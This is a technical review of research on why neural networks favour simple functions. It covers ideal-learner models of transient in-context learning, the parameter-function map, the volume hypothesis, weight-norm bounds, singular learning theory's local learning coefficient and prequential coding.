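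Both descriptions can be true at once. Raventós and colleagues measured the distance from ridge regression, which is G in this setting, and the new networks also kept getting closer to it. Generalization reverses only if the distance from G starts growing. That happened in a network trained on 64 tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues think networks trained on more tasks would probably do the same after much longer training, which may be right but is an extrapolation.

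The new networks were also trained on far fewer tasks than the thresholds in the original study, which were in the thousands, and the small network in that study had also reversed with so few tasks. Thresholds differ between networks, so this comparison is rough, but runs with 256 or 512 tasks are weak evidence about what happens above the thresholds. Still, the logistic trend is a reason to doubt that any threshold is permanent.

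### Repairs and exclusions

The model failed in the three classification experiments in which each item had 16 dimensions instead of eight. With few training items, M and G had almost the same loss in these experiments, and their code compressed to about the same size. The formula therefore favoured neither strongly, yet the transformers behaved almost exactly like M. In response, Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the code size of G by five in these three experiments only. This made the fit good, although the model still gave M too little weight at some low diversities.

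They interpret the failure as a sign that memorizing a few items is much easier for a transformer than copying labels from its context. This is plausible, but they chose the factor of five after seeing the mismatch. A measure of complexity that needs this kind of correction cannot predict which of two solutions will be simpler for a transformer.

Many networks also never reached M, although an ideal learner would. When the step size in gradient descent stayed constant, their positions levelled off partway, for example in the balls-and-urns runs with 256 urns. Wurgaft and colleagues tried annealing (gradually reducing the step size), which they loosely compared to sampling algorithms that find the best solution more reliably if they cool slowly.

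Annealing brought some networks closer to the predicted path, and the experiment on the time to transience relied on it. In regression, however, annealing worked when the step size rose to its full value over the first 500 steps but failed when this warm-up took 5,000. Longer training could also bring the plateau back. The ideal-learner model has no counterpart to the step size, so it cannot explain why annealing helps or predict when it will fail.

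The scores also leave out the start of training, before any mixture of M and G reproduces the networks well. Wurgaft and colleagues chose the cut-off heuristically. For regression, they placed it where the best mixture's error was above its minimum by 10% of the range between the lowest and highest error. For the other settings, they used 20%.

The scores also exclude new tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how well the networks performed on these tasks, which reveals transience, but did not test whether the mixture formula predicts the networks' outputs on them.

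### Tests and alternatives from 2026

The model compares only two strategies, though Wurgaft and colleagues expected adding more to be straightforward. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied a setting that needs four. They trained transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. A network can memorize the training chains or generalize to new ones, and either way it can use the frequencies of single symbols or of neighbouring pairs.

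At intermediate diversity, networks generalized from pairs and later memorized. This range began at about 94 chains. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks at this boundary that differed only in their random seeds. Some learned to generalize from pairs early, while others had not done so after 50,000 steps.

A formula that depends only on N and D makes the same prediction for all 64 networks, so it would miss at least one of the two groups. The maps from the earlier study could not reveal this kind of split because they contain only one network for each diversity. The split depends on a solution that forms abruptly, so it may not occur in the balls-and-urns task. Still, the result shows that an average balance between strategies can fail to describe any individual network.

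For the largest numbers of chains, D, the time between generalizing from pairs and starting to memorize grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − D)². Gibson and colleagues infer that with more than about 7,000 chains their network would never memorize, and they suggest that it lacks the capacity to store so many. In the ideal-learner model, by contrast, the crossover to memorization can happen with any finite number of tasks. It is unclear from this experiment which view is right, because 7,000 is an extrapolation and the training loss with many chains was still slowly falling.

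Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, returned to balls and urns and derived the shift from G to M without any fitted constants. They call the earlier framework "phenomenological", meaning that it describes the transition without deriving when it happens from the data alone. Their own explanation counts the numbers that a learner has to estimate. With k colours, M requires k − 1 proportions for each of the D urns. If the training set has n sequences of T draws each, an ideal learner that is still estimating these proportions has an average excess loss of about

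D(k − 1) / (2nT)

G is a rule for turning colour counts into predictions, and a learner can estimate it with about k² numbers, regardless of the number of urns. With many urns, G therefore becomes available first, and M becomes available once the total number of draws, nT, is well above D × k. Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-layer transformers with many combinations of D and k. When they plotted the loss on the training urns against nT/(Dk), the curves fell onto a single line and declined at the predicted rate.

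This supports the idea of a simple solution followed by a more complex one, without relying on compressed file sizes. The amount of data needed for the switch grows in direct proportion to D, whereas the earlier experiment found faster growth. Both results could hold because they measure different quantities. Here, n is the number of sequences in a fixed training set, and the networks' losses come from the checkpoint that did best on validation data. Wurgaft and colleagues counted training steps, each with fresh sequences, and the number of steps could grow faster than linearly even if the data needed does not.

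For 512 urns with eight colours and 128 draws per sequence, the formula gives an excess loss of only about 0.003 per draw after 5,000 sequences. The ten-million-step run at this diversity used 64 sequences per step, or 640 million in total. Lack of information about the urns can hardly explain such a long delay. Most of the delay must come from how slowly gradient descent uses the data. The ideal-learner model represents this slowness with the fitted constants α and γ but does not explain it.

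*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) presents the most direct challenge. Turnbull and Simon changed the time to memorization in regression without changing the number of tasks. In their theory, kernel machines, which learn a weighted combination of fixed features, learn the simpler statistics of the training tasks first. The average task and the spread in each direction are enough to approximate ridge regression, and only finer statistics distinguish the actual training tasks from other draws with the same average and spread. On this view, the generalizing solution is a partly learned version of the memorizing solution.

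In one experiment, a network with a fixed first layer learned from only four regression tasks, each with three hidden numbers. Turnbull and Simon chose tasks that averaged to zero and had the same spread in every direction. The network generalized almost perfectly to new tasks and had not memorized the four training tasks after a billion samples.

They then trained 12-layer transformers on three sets of 256 tasks, all with the same average and spread. One set consisted of ordinary Gaussian draws. The other two were symmetric, one with reduced kurtosis (a statistic that reflects how heavy a distribution's tails are) and the other with none. All the transformers first approached ridge regression. Those trained on the Gaussian draws began to memorize earliest, those trained on the reduced-kurtosis set began later, and those trained on the set with no kurtosis generalized until the end of training.

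The ideal-learner model has no obvious way to predict that transformers memorize symmetric task sets later. The memorizing predictor M has to store 256 tasks in every case, and Turnbull and Simon found that its error on new tasks differed only slightly between the sets. In a symmetric set, every task has a mirror image, so a good compressor could store half the table and reconstruct the rest. That would make M simpler and lead the model to predict earlier memorization. File size may be a poor guide to what is complex for a transformer, as the factor of five in classification also suggests. The model would then need a measure of complexity that depends on the network and on the statistics of the tasks as well as their number.

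## The view that simple functions win because most weight settings produce them

A measure of complexity suited to a particular network might come from the network itself. Many different weight settings compute the same function, and some functions have far more of these settings than others. If simple functions have the most, even a search that doesn't favor simplicity will usually end at a simple function. The preference for simplicity would then come from the architecture, and nobody would need to build it into the training procedure.

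### Counting weight settings

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, gave this idea its standard form. The parameter-function map assigns to each setting of the weights the function that the network computes with it. Drawing the weights at random, as experimenters do before training, then gives every function f a probability:

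P(f) = the probability that random weights compute f

Even a single artificial neuron shows how uneven these probabilities can be. Suppose it has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Twelve of them compute the function that always outputs 0, and four compute the function that always outputs 1. The other eleven each compute a different function, such as "x₁ and x₂". So 16 of the 27 settings compute one of the two constant functions, which are the simplest.

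Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so a function is a list of 128 output bits, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. In samples of up to 10 billion random weight settings, some functions appeared many times. If all functions were equally likely, no feasible sample would contain the same one twice. The r-th most frequent function had a probability close to 1/(89r).

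If this pattern holds down to the rarest function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, since 10 billion samples are too few to measure probabilities far below 10^−10. Every frequent function had low complexity according to a Lempel-Ziv measure, which detects repeated patterns in the 128 bits much as a file compressor does. Changing the distribution of the random weights made little difference.

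### Why frequent functions should be simple

A result from algorithmic information theory predicts this link between frequency and simplicity:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f.

A function that random weights often produce has a short description. The description can start with the architecture and the distribution of the weights, which take few bits to specify because a short program can define even a very large network. These determine P(f), the probability that random weights produce f, for every function f, so each function can be assigned a code word, with shorter words for more probable functions. A function with probability P needs a code word of about log₂(1/P) bits. If random weights produce a function once in a million draws, about 20 bits are enough to pick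 it out, so it can't be complex.

The argument does not work in reverse, because a simple function may still be rare. Even a network that produced all 2^128 functions equally often would satisfy the bound. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the bound describes the form any bias would take but does not prove that one exists. The evidence that networks are biased comes from sampling them.

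To connect P(f) with performance on new data, they used a theorem from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits the average error of a learner that picks functions at random. Let P(U) be the probability that random weights fit all m training examples. If the learner picks among the fitting functions in proportion to P(f), then with confidence 1 − δ its expected error ε satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

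Suppose there are 10,000 examples with two possible labels, and random weights fit them all with probability e^(−1,000). Nobody could find such weights by guessing, but with δ = 0.05 the theorem still limits the error to about 10%. If the labels are random, that probability, P(U), averages 2^(−10,000), and the limit rises to about 50%, the same error as guessing the labels. The theorem therefore gives a useful guarantee for the same network only when the data are regular, as the experiments of Zhang and colleagues would suggest.

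This guarantee assumes, as Valle Pérez and colleagues state informally, that SGD samples the weight settings with zero training error close to uniformly. This means its results are distributed roughly as if it guessed weights at random until the training error was zero, although SGD doesn't actually work that way.

### Comparing gradient descent with random sampling

Mingard and colleagues tested this assumption in a 2020 study. They trained between 10,000 and 1,000,000 copies of each network from different random starting weights, and usually stopped training each copy as soon as it labelled the whole training set correctly. They treated two copies as having learned the same function if both gave the same labels to a small test set, usually 100 images. They estimated the probability that SGD finds a given function as the share of copies that learned it.

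For comparison they needed the Bayesian posterior. Drawing random weights and keeping only those that fit the training data would take far too long with 10,000 images, so they used a Gaussian process instead. As the layers of a random network become infinitely wide, the distribution of its outputs approaches a Gaussian that can be calculated exactly. They could condition this Gaussian on the training labels and sample from it.

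The datasets were handwritten digits (MNIST, split into even and odd), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST, split into two groups), film reviews and radar measurements of the ionosphere. The networks included fully connected, convolutional and recurrent ones.

The most detailed results are for a fully connected network on MNIST, with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. There are about 10^30 ways to label 100 test images with two labels, and more than half of them are wrong on 47 to 53 images. Yet the same few tens of labelings accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and the Gaussian process. A labeling's probability under SGD was typically within a factor of ten of its probability under the Gaussian process. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

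Comparing whole labelings is a stricter test than comparing error rates. The neural tangent kernel, a theory of gradient descent with infinitely wide layers and tiny steps, had an average error of 1.69%, but samples from it missed labelings that SGD produced about a third of the time. Random sampling described SGD better in this case than this idealized theory of gradient descent did.

The comparison covers only labelings frequent enough to appear in the samples, so Mingard and colleagues could only conjecture how rarely SGD finds the bad ones. The match may also depend on the width of the networks. Mingard (2025) explains in the doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* that, for the match to hold, the weights below the last layer must stay close to their starting values, as is expected in very wide networks with the usual settings. The Gaussian process leaves out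 feature learning, in which those layers change substantially.

### A case small enough to count

The Boolean system with seven inputs shows how strong the bias has to be. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) trained a network with ten layers of 40 units on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations and tested it on the other 64. This leaves 2^64, or about 2 × 10^19, functions that fit the training data perfectly. A learner that picked one of them at random would get half the test combinations wrong on average.

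A mild preference for simple functions is not enough, because there are about 2^K functions of complexity K. If each has a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K), the total for that level of complexity is proportional to

2^K × 2^(−K) = 1

The number of functions grows with complexity about as fast as the probability of each one falls, so random weights are about as likely to produce a function of 20 bits as one of 120 bits. This also explains the frequency pattern in the earlier experiment. A function of complexity K has a rank of about 2^K, because about that many functions are simpler, so a probability of 2^(−K) is about one over the rank.

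If the prior falls more slowly, as 2^(−αK) with α below 1, the total weight of all functions with complexity K grows as 2^((1−α)K). As a rough calculation, suppose there are 64 binary training labels. A function unrelated to the target matches all of them with probability 2^(−64), while the target always does. For α = 1, a target of complexity K keeps a weight of about 2^(−K), and the unrelated functions together keep about 2^(−64). The target therefore outweighs them if its complexity is below about 64 bits. For smaller α, it must also overcome the greater total weight of complex functions, whose complexities reach 128 bits.

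| α | Total prior at complexity K | Most complex target that 64 examples can single out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constant | About 64 bits |
| 0.75 | Grows as 2^(0.25K) | About 43 bits |
| 0.5 | Grows as 2^(0.5K) | None |

The calculation ignores small constants and functions that differ from the target on only a few inputs, but it shows that a prior can strongly favour simple functions and still be useless.

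Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied the bias toward simple functions by changing the spread of the random starting weights. Their network used tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs. Large weights make such a network chaotic, so slightly different inputs can produce unrelated outputs. With a weight scale of 1, the total prior probability of the functions at each level of complexity was nearly the same. With a scale of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more probable than the average function, but random weights nearly always produced complex functions.

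They then trained both versions from 1,000 random starts. On simple targets, the network with the larger weights generalized much worse and typically learned functions more complex than the target. With a scale of 1, the most common function was typically simpler than the target. Neither version generalized well on very complex targets.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the architecture and the data stayed the same while the bias changed. However, the scale of the starting weights also affects how gradient descent moves. Mingard, Rees and colleagues dealt with this partly by predicting the complexity of the trained functions without simulating any training:

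P(K | training data) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m

P(K) is the total prior at complexity K, ε(K) is the error rate of the best functions at that complexity, and m is the number of training examples. The last factor is the chance that such a function fits all m examples. The predictions captured the main trends for both weight scales and several training set sizes. But they concern only the mix of complexities, so they are a coarser test than comparing individual labelings on MNIST.

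Larger starting weights also made fully connected networks generalize worse on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Those systems are too big for the same calculation, so the explanation there depends on their resemblance to the Boolean case.

### How much the optimizer contributes

In later experiments in Mingard's thesis, trained networks did not always match randomly sampled ones. Chaotic networks trained on MNIST made far fewer errors than typical samples from the corresponding Gaussian process. They behaved more like a majority vote over many samples, apparently because gradient descent learns the strongest patterns first and adds little of the noise that each random sample contains. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, SGD and the Gaussian process had similar overall accuracy but classified different images correctly. Mingard concludes that P(f) is not enough to understand generalization.

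A more direct way to separate the architecture from the optimizer is to skip training and draw random weights until a network fits the data. Chiang and colleagues did this in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023) and concluded that such networks generalize about as well as trained ones. This became known as the volume hypothesis, the idea that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up much more space than those that do not. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) reproduced the result with a different loss function, but could not with an architecture designed to have no simplicity bias. They concluded that the result depends on how the weights determine the function rather than on the loss.

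Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that Chiang and colleagues' comparison of SGD with random sampling was flawed because it started SGD from unusually large weights. These weights produce extreme outputs, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the predicted labels are right, and SGD nearly stops. Peleg and Hein trained small convolutional networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. From the large starting weights, SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy, compared with 82.8% for random sampling. From standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Random sampling did no better than before, because rescaling a layer in these networks does not change the labels they predict.

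Peleg and Hein also varied the networks' width and depth. Widening the networks improved SGD's results but had little effect on random sampling's, so they attribute the benefit of width to the optimizer. Deepening the networks hurt both methods similarly, which suggests that the architecture is responsible. These results come from tasks with two classes and at most a few dozen training images, because the time needed to find a fitting network by random sampling grows exponentially with the number of images.

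Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used a method from statistical physics to study larger training sets. Their networks had weights of only +1 or −1, about 76,000 in the basic version. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and steers towards combinations of training and test accuracy that it has rarely visited. It estimates how many weight settings produce each combination from how strongly it must steer to visit them all equally often. These estimates give the typical test accuracy of a random network that fits all the training images.

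| MNIST training images | Typical random network | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

These are test accuracies for the basic network. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer is essential for small datasets, but that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks and the architecture matters more as datasets grow. This could reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues (2026), who estimated volumes for larger datasets and often found that typical networks that fit the training data generalize as well as trained ones.

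Whether the optimizer's advantage disappears as the number of images grows depends on the optimizer and on how one measures the advantage. The gaps in accuracy shrink, but such gaps tend to narrow as every method improves. At 600 images, random networks were still 5 to 14 percentage points behind across all the networks and both datasets in the study. In the table, random networks make 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600. Compared with SGD, the ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.4.

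Mathematical work supports at least part of the volume hypothesis. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network of width W and depth D whose weights are drawn uniformly from all bounded settings that fit the data. They prove that if a smaller network of width w and depth d can represent the true function closely, the random network's error rate is at most about

w d W D / n

for n training examples, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The large network has about W²D weights, so the bound can be far smaller than a count of its weights would suggest.

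The proof shows that a large network can contain a small one in a great many ways. Roughly, only the weights that could interfere with the small network have to stay close to particular values, and the rest can vary freely. With w = 10 and W = 1,000, about one weight in a hundred is constrained. Each training example rules out some of the weight settings that generalize badly but none of those that contain the small network, so with enough data almost all the remaining settings contain it. A weaker guarantee holds even if some training labels are wrong.

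The theorem shows that if a small network explains the data and there are enough examples, good generalization does not require a clever optimizer. This may take many examples. With w = 10, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the product wWD is already 100,000, and the remaining factors raise the number of examples needed further. The theorem also applies to random sampling and does not establish how closely SGD resembles it.

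On this evidence, the architecture explains why networks generalize far better than a function chosen at random from those that fit the training data, but it doesn't fully explain how well trained networks perform. The optimizer also contributes, by an amount that depends on the starting weights, the network's width and the amount of data.

### Small weights and short programs

The size of the weights offers another possible link between networks and Kolmogorov complexity. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, would favour simple functions if they need less total weight than complex ones. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a version of this for looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly and add to their working memory at each step. The result is

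minimum weight norm ≈ δ^p × K(f) / log₂ K(f)

The norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, each raised to a fixed power p (2 for standard weight decay), and δ is the spacing between allowed weight values. The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows without limit. Despite the paper's title, the norm is therefore proportional to K(f) divided by its logarithm, not to K(f) itself.

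The logarithm arises because a network can store information in the positions of its nonzero weights. Each weight's limited precision means its value holds a fixed number of bits, but the bits needed to specify its position grow with the logarithm of the number of possible positions. By this formula, a program of one million bits needs roughly 50,000 nonzero weights of the smallest size. Musat proves the result in both directions. A list of the nonzero weights, together with a fixed simulator, is a program for the function, so a small norm implies a short program. Conversely, a looped transformer can store any program in a sparse grid of weights and run it with a fixed set of additional weights.

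Therefore, if the weight penalty has the right strength for the task, the best possible solution under weight decay compresses the data almost as well as the most probable solution under the 2^(−K) prior. Musat's theorem makes the demanding assumptions that the network can run any program, that its weights have fixed precision, and that training finds the global optimum. It does not cover what gradient descent actually finds. Weight decay also cannot be the whole explanation, since the image classifiers of Zhang and colleagues generalized well without it.

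A low minimum norm also does not imply a high P(f), because the norm of the smallest network that computes a function is a different quantity from the number of networks that compute it. Musat studied looped transformers of increasing size with random weights and found that if the expected number of nonzero weights stays finite, almost all the networks never output anything. If that number grows without limit, networks with small norms become vanishingly rare. It is an open question whether random networks in the second case could still favour short programs.

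The counting argument from the Boolean case also applies here. Because of the logarithm, a prior that falls exponentially with the minimum norm falls too slowly in K to offset the 2^K growth in the number of functions. As Musat points out, the prior's total is therefore infinite.

In an example from Mingard's thesis, the weight norm and P(f), the probability that random weights produce a function f, favour different solutions. For a simplified network on Boolean inputs, the minimum norm needed to represent a function corresponds to the length of its shortest formula made of "and" conditions joined by "or". Without weight decay, the learner sampled functions roughly in proportion to P(f). With weight decay, it moved to small weights that random sampling rarely produces, and it generalized much better on functions such as parity, which is true when an odd number of certain inputs are 1, so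 weight decay had added a useful bias that P(f) lacked.

### Bayesian in form, mechanistic in content

The argument from weight settings has the structure of Bayes' rule, with P(f) as the prior. A Bayesian prior usually represents what a learner believes or ought to believe before seeing the data, but P(f) is a property of a physical system. An experimenter can measure it by sampling weights and change it by choosing different units or a different weight scale. The argument does not require the network to be rational. If most weight settings produced complex functions, the same reasoning would predict poor generalization, as it does for the chaotic networks.

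Wurgaft and colleagues had to estimate the prior in their ideal-learner model from compressed file size. Measuring P(f) directly for the memorizing and generalizing predictors would test that estimate, but nobody yet has a practical way to do this for a transformer, because random weights would almost never produce either predictor.

The argument is incomplete as a mechanistic account. It explains the outcome by how much weight space each function occupies, and omits the path training takes through that space. Singular learning theory comes closer to the training process by measuring the volume around a particular solution. P(f) also combines all weight settings that compute the same function, whatever circuits they contain. In the MNIST experiments, "the same function" meant the same labels on 100 test images, so two networks counted as identical could use different circuits and label other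 images differently.

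## The view that the shape of the loss sets the price of complexity

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed for more than two decades, concerns the region of weight space around a solution. Some solutions work only with very precise weights, while others still work after large changes to the weights. In this theory, a solution is simple if its weights need little precision, and a Bayesian learner penalizes every solution that needs more.

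### The effective number of weights

If a network with two weights turns an input x into w₁w₂x, and the correct output is x, then any pair of weights whose product is 1 is a perfect solution, such as 1 and 1 or 2 and 0.5. These pairs form a curve. Moving along the curve doesn't change the output, and only moving off it raises the loss, so the network behaves as if it had one weight. Statisticians call models with this kind of redundancy singular, and neural networks have a great deal of it.

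Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted Watanabe's measure of redundancy to individual solutions. Take all the weight settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of the solution's own loss. As ε shrinks, the volume V of this set shrinks roughly as a power of ε:

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Without redundancy, it equals half the number of weights, so 2λ acts as an effective number of weights. In the example above, λ is 1/2 instead of 1.

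The coefficient λ also depends on how flat the loss is. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, and reducing the tolerance by a factor of 10,000 reduces the volume by the same factor. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, λ is 1/4, and the same reduction in tolerance reduces the volume by a factor of 10.

### Free energy and the switch between solutions

The free energy F of a region is the negative logarithm of its total posterior weight, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. For a region around a solution with average loss L on n training examples, Watanabe showed that

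F ≈ nL + λ log n

The second term follows from the volume formula. If a weight setting's average loss is higher by 1/n, the probability it assigns to all n examples falls by a factor of e. Settings with much higher loss than that contribute little, so the volume that matters is proportional to (1/n)^λ, and its negative logarithm is λ log n. The penalty on complex solutions therefore increases with more data, because the weights have to be more precise. But this penalty grows only with log n, while the advantage of a lower loss grows with n.

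Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.52 and a λ of 20, and a complex one has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 100 (invented values).

| Examples (n) | F of the simple solution | F of the complex solution | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,384 | 5,921 | Simple |
| 42,600 | 22,365 | 22,366 | About equal |
| 100,000 | 52,230 | 51,151 | Complex |

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) explains that the preference switches when n/log n reaches the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. Here that ratio is 80/0.02, or 4,000. This calculation ignores smaller terms in the free energy, which can matter when n is low.

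The switch is abrupt. Just 300 examples after the crossing point, the odds favour the complex solution by over 200 to 1. Transformers switch far more gradually, which is one reason Wurgaft and colleagues needed a formula in which evidence accumulates more slowly than the number of training steps.

The coefficient λ is also related to performance on new data. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), an ideal Bayesian learner's expected error is about λ/n, so among solutions that fit equally well, the most probable also generalize best. This assumes that the network can represent the true distribution exactly and that new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Tests on new regression tasks violate the second assumption. A post from Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, derives a bound that does not need it, but the relevant volume then includes only weights that match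 a good predictor on every possible input, which makes the volume smaller and the complexity penalty larger.

### Measuring the coefficient in a trained network

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a transformer. Lau and colleagues estimate it by starting from the trained weights and taking many small gradient steps with random noise added, while a weak pull keeps the weights near the starting point. They then record how much the loss rises on average:

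estimated λ = nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at the solution)

The factor nβ sets how strongly the sampling favours low losses. Settings with higher losses fill more volume, according to the power law, but the sampler visits each one exponentially less often. The two effects balance at an average increase in loss of λ/(nβ), so multiplying that increase by nβ gives λ. With nβ = 30, for example, an average increase of 0.5 means that λ is about 15.

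The method gave accurate results for deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, whose true values are known. The true values for ordinary networks are unknown, so only comparisons between similar networks are informative. In one such comparison, Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and found that larger step sizes, smaller batches and higher momentum all led to a lower λ and better test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs.

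### Transience in regression transformers

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used the theory to explain why transformers first generalize and later memorize. They repeated the regression experiment of Raventós and colleagues with a two-layer transformer of 2.65 million weights. They trained separate networks at task diversities D ranging from 1 to 32,768, and one more on an unlimited supply of tasks. Each task set contained all the smaller ones, so every network saw the first task. Each network trained for 150,000 steps, with 1,024 sequences per step.

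Carroll and colleagues compared the networks by recording each one's predictions on 512 sequences from the shared task throughout training. They then used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which these predictions varied. The analysis did not use the memorizing predictor M or the generalizing predictor G (ridge regression), yet the second direction corresponded closely to the difference between them. The first two directions captured only 27.5% of the variation, and random drift can also produce curved paths in such plots, so the researchers relied on the paths only because these agreed with the networks' errors on new tasks.

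With very few tasks, the networks went straight to M. With 16 to 128 tasks, they first moved towards G and then turned to M. With 182 or 256 they ended between the two, and with 362 or more they stayed near G. The error on new tasks was lowest after about 2,600 steps with 16 tasks and about 14,700 steps with 128.

The free-energy formula accounts for these three patterns as follows:

- With few tasks, M has both a lower loss and a lower λ than G, so nothing favours G at any stage.
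- With an intermediate number, M has a lower loss but a higher λ, so G is preferable at first and M later.
- With many tasks, M's advantage in loss is small and its λ should be much higher, so G remains preferable for a very long time.

The measurements agreed with the first two patterns. M's advantage in loss shrank as D grew. The estimated λ of the networks that memorized rose with D and passed G's at about the diversity where transience began. This comparison is less reliable because the sampling had not fully converged for the fully trained networks with few tasks.

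Above 32 tasks, the estimated λ of the memorizing networks stopped rising, which Carroll and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that these networks may only approximate M. If the estimates are right, the shrinking difference in loss must account for most of the later onset of memorization between 32 and 128 tasks. With many tasks, no network reached M, so nobody could measure the high λ that the explanation of the third pattern depends on.

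Like Wurgaft's model, the theory implies that networks should eventually reach M at any finite D. To explain why the networks with many tasks did not, Carroll and colleagues consider whether those networks lacked the capacity to memorize, needed more training, had lost the ability to change, or simply did not learn as a Bayesian would. They reach no firm conclusion, though smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, which somewhat supports the capacity explanation. Holding the step size constant after the first 50,000 steps may also have contributed, since many of Wurgaft's networks stalled before reaching M under a constant step size.

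Insufficient data is an unlikely explanation, based on a rough calculation. If each training sequence counted as one example, n would reach 154 million by the end of training, and n/log n would be about 8 million. Even if M's λ were higher by 100, M would win with a loss advantage of about 0.00001. If these networks could represent M, each training sequence probably counted for much less than one example. The theory has no rule for converting training steps into n, so it predicts the order of events in transience but not their timing.

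### Two ways to measure complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues measure complexity by compressed file size. They can calculate this for M with any number of tasks without looking at a network's weights, so they can make predictions before training. But the measure is the same for every architecture, so they had to correct it to fit their transformers.

The local learning coefficient depends on the architecture and the data, so in principle it could explain why copying labels from the context is harder for a transformer than memorizing a few items. But experimenters can measure it only in a network that has already learned the solution. They can't use it to measure the complexity of an idealized predictor, and therefore can't use it to predict how a network will behave when one of the two solutions never appears.

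The two measures also enter the trade-off differently. A program has a fixed length, so the penalty in Wurgaft's formula stays the same throughout training. The penalty in the free energy keeps growing, because weights are real numbers and are worth specifying more precisely when there are more data.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) analyses description length using a code in which a sender first describes a model and then uses it to encode the data. Models that occupy more weight space get shorter descriptions. The paper proves that, if the network can represent the true distribution, this code can keep the message within about λ log n of the ideal length. It also reports tests on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion weights. Models with a higher estimated λ were harder to compress, and when the models were compressed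 by storing each weight in fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training.

However, that experiment compressed a network's weights, not a program for the function the network computes. The Goodfire post considers whether the two kinds of description generally have similar lengths. Its author thinks that a general-purpose computer can probably imitate any network with little added description length, but that many architectures can't imitate a general-purpose computer. A function with a short program could therefore need very precise weights, or might not fit in the network at all.

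### The price of simplicity in next-token prediction

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, derive a related trade-off from the training objective. They use prequential coding, a method of compressing data with a learning algorithm. A sender and a receiver share the algorithm but not the data. The sender encodes the first item with an untrained model. Both then train the model on that item, use it to encode the second, and continue in this way. An item to which the current model gives probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits, so the total is

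code length = the sum of log₂(1/p) over all items, each predicted from the items before it

A transformer trained to predict the next token also minimizes this total, apart from the choice of units. The transformer acts as the learning algorithm, and its internal state after reading the context acts as the trained model.

The code length includes a penalty for complexity because a model that takes many examples to learn makes poor predictions in the meantime. In the balls-and-urns task, G, which adds one to the count of each colour, needs 100.1 bits to encode a particular series of 100 draws with 60 red balls. A receiver who already knew that 60% of the balls were red would need only 97.1 bits. The extra 3.0 bits come from having to learn the proportion from the draws. Singular learning theory gives a similar figure of 3.3 bits, which is λ log₂ 100 with a λ of 1/2 for one unknown proportion.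 *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) likewise uses the prequential code length to estimate the description length of the final model alone.

Elmoznino and colleagues compared two training objectives on the same architecture. Some networks learned to predict new examples, which is the usual objective, and others learned to reproduce the label of an example already in the context. On regression tasks and the code-breaking game Mastermind, the usual objective gave better predictions from short contexts, and the two were equally good with long ones. Given 15 noisy points from a line or a cubic curve, the networks trained to reproduce labels fitted needlessly complicated curves. The result supports the theory, but the test was easy to pass, because no one would expect practice at reproducing known labels to teach a network to handle noise.

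Other results show that a good objective is not enough. With plenty of data, small networks trained by SGD on a single Mastermind code did better than transformers that had to infer the code from context. GPT-4 did worse on Mastermind than a baseline that used only the label frequencies in the context.

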